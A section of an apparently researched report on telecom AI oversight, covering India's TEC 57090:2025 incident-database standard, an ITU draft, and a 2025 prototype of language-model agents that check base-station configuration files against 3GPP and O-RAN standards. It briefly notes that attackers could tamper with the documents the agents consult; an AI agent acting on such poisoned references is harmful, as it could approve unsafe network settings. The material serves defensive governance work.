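A single operator may see too few failures to recognise a pattern. If one of its cells on the coast switches off for no clear reason, the operator's engineers may blame a faulty report. If five operators record the same behaviour with the same model version, there is strong reason to suspect the model.

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has published a standard, TEC 57090:2025, to help operators pool such reports. It covers databases of AI incidents in telecoms and other critical digital infrastructure. Its schema sets out what information each report contains, and its taxonomy provides shared categories. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) explains that a common format is needed because the records in existing public databases are hard to combine. The databases differ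 in structure, and some lack the detail needed for a thorough analysis.

Incident reports can also reveal flaws that tests miss. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI incident reporting into telecommunications law and policy*, describe a model that appears to work perfectly in testing but gives worse service to users away from one diagonal path. They note that an operator's standard tests wouldn't detect this.

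A common format doesn't oblige anyone to report incidents. To estimate how often a type of rApp fails, operators would also need to know how many networks use it without trouble, because ten incidents among 12 networks suggest a much higher failure rate than ten among 1,000. British operators' contracts should at least allow them to share details of security issues, as measure M10.46 requires.

India is also working on an international version for broadband cable networks through the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecoms. India proposed a revision of the draft in June 2026. ITU's *Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Integrated Broadband Cable Networks* lists the work as still under study.

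### Automated compliance checking

Much of the rechecking has to be automatic because there are several new models a year and settings change often. *Agentic AI for 6G* (Chatzimiltis, Boloursaz Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system of language-model agents that would compare radio network software, settings and live events with security standards, then correct violations.

Their prototype covers a small part of this plan. It checks configuration files for a base station's central unit against about 1,000 pages of 3GPP and O-RAN documents. One agent writes search queries to find the relevant passages, and a second uses those passages to judge the file and propose corrections. A third criticises the result, and the process repeats until the agents agree or reach a limit.

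The researchers tried the system on four files, three times each, with three language models:

| Setup | Accuracy | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without the documents | 50–67% | 31–56 seconds |
| Simple document search | 17–33% | 37–98 seconds |
| Search queries from a dedicated agent | 67–83% | 54–126 seconds |

Simple searching made the results worse, probably because irrelevant passages distracted the models. The best setup did better than using no documents, but only by two correct answers in 12 runs for each model. The system sometimes found a real violation but cited the wrong standard, which would be awkward in a dispute with a supplier.

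The language models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But a better model wouldn't fix the prototype's instructions, which told the agents not to fail a file for lacking a security feature such as encryption. A file with no encryption settings could therefore pass.

An operator that made 100 configuration changes a month would get about 17 wrong verdicts at the prototype's best accuracy. Some would be false alarms, but others could approve an unsafe setting. Chatzimiltis and colleagues recommend that people approve changes until operators have good reason to trust the system, and that operators have a way to return to the last safe version. They also warn that attackers could target the agents, for example by tampering with the documents they consult.

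For the rApp, such a system could check whether the service account has too many privileges or the platform uses weak encryption, but not whether the model's forecasts are right. An operator can already automate many of the most useful checks without a language model. After every change, a script can compare the model's hash, the switching threshold, the protected list and the caps with their approved values. If any of them differ, it can block the rApp's commands until someone has approved the change.
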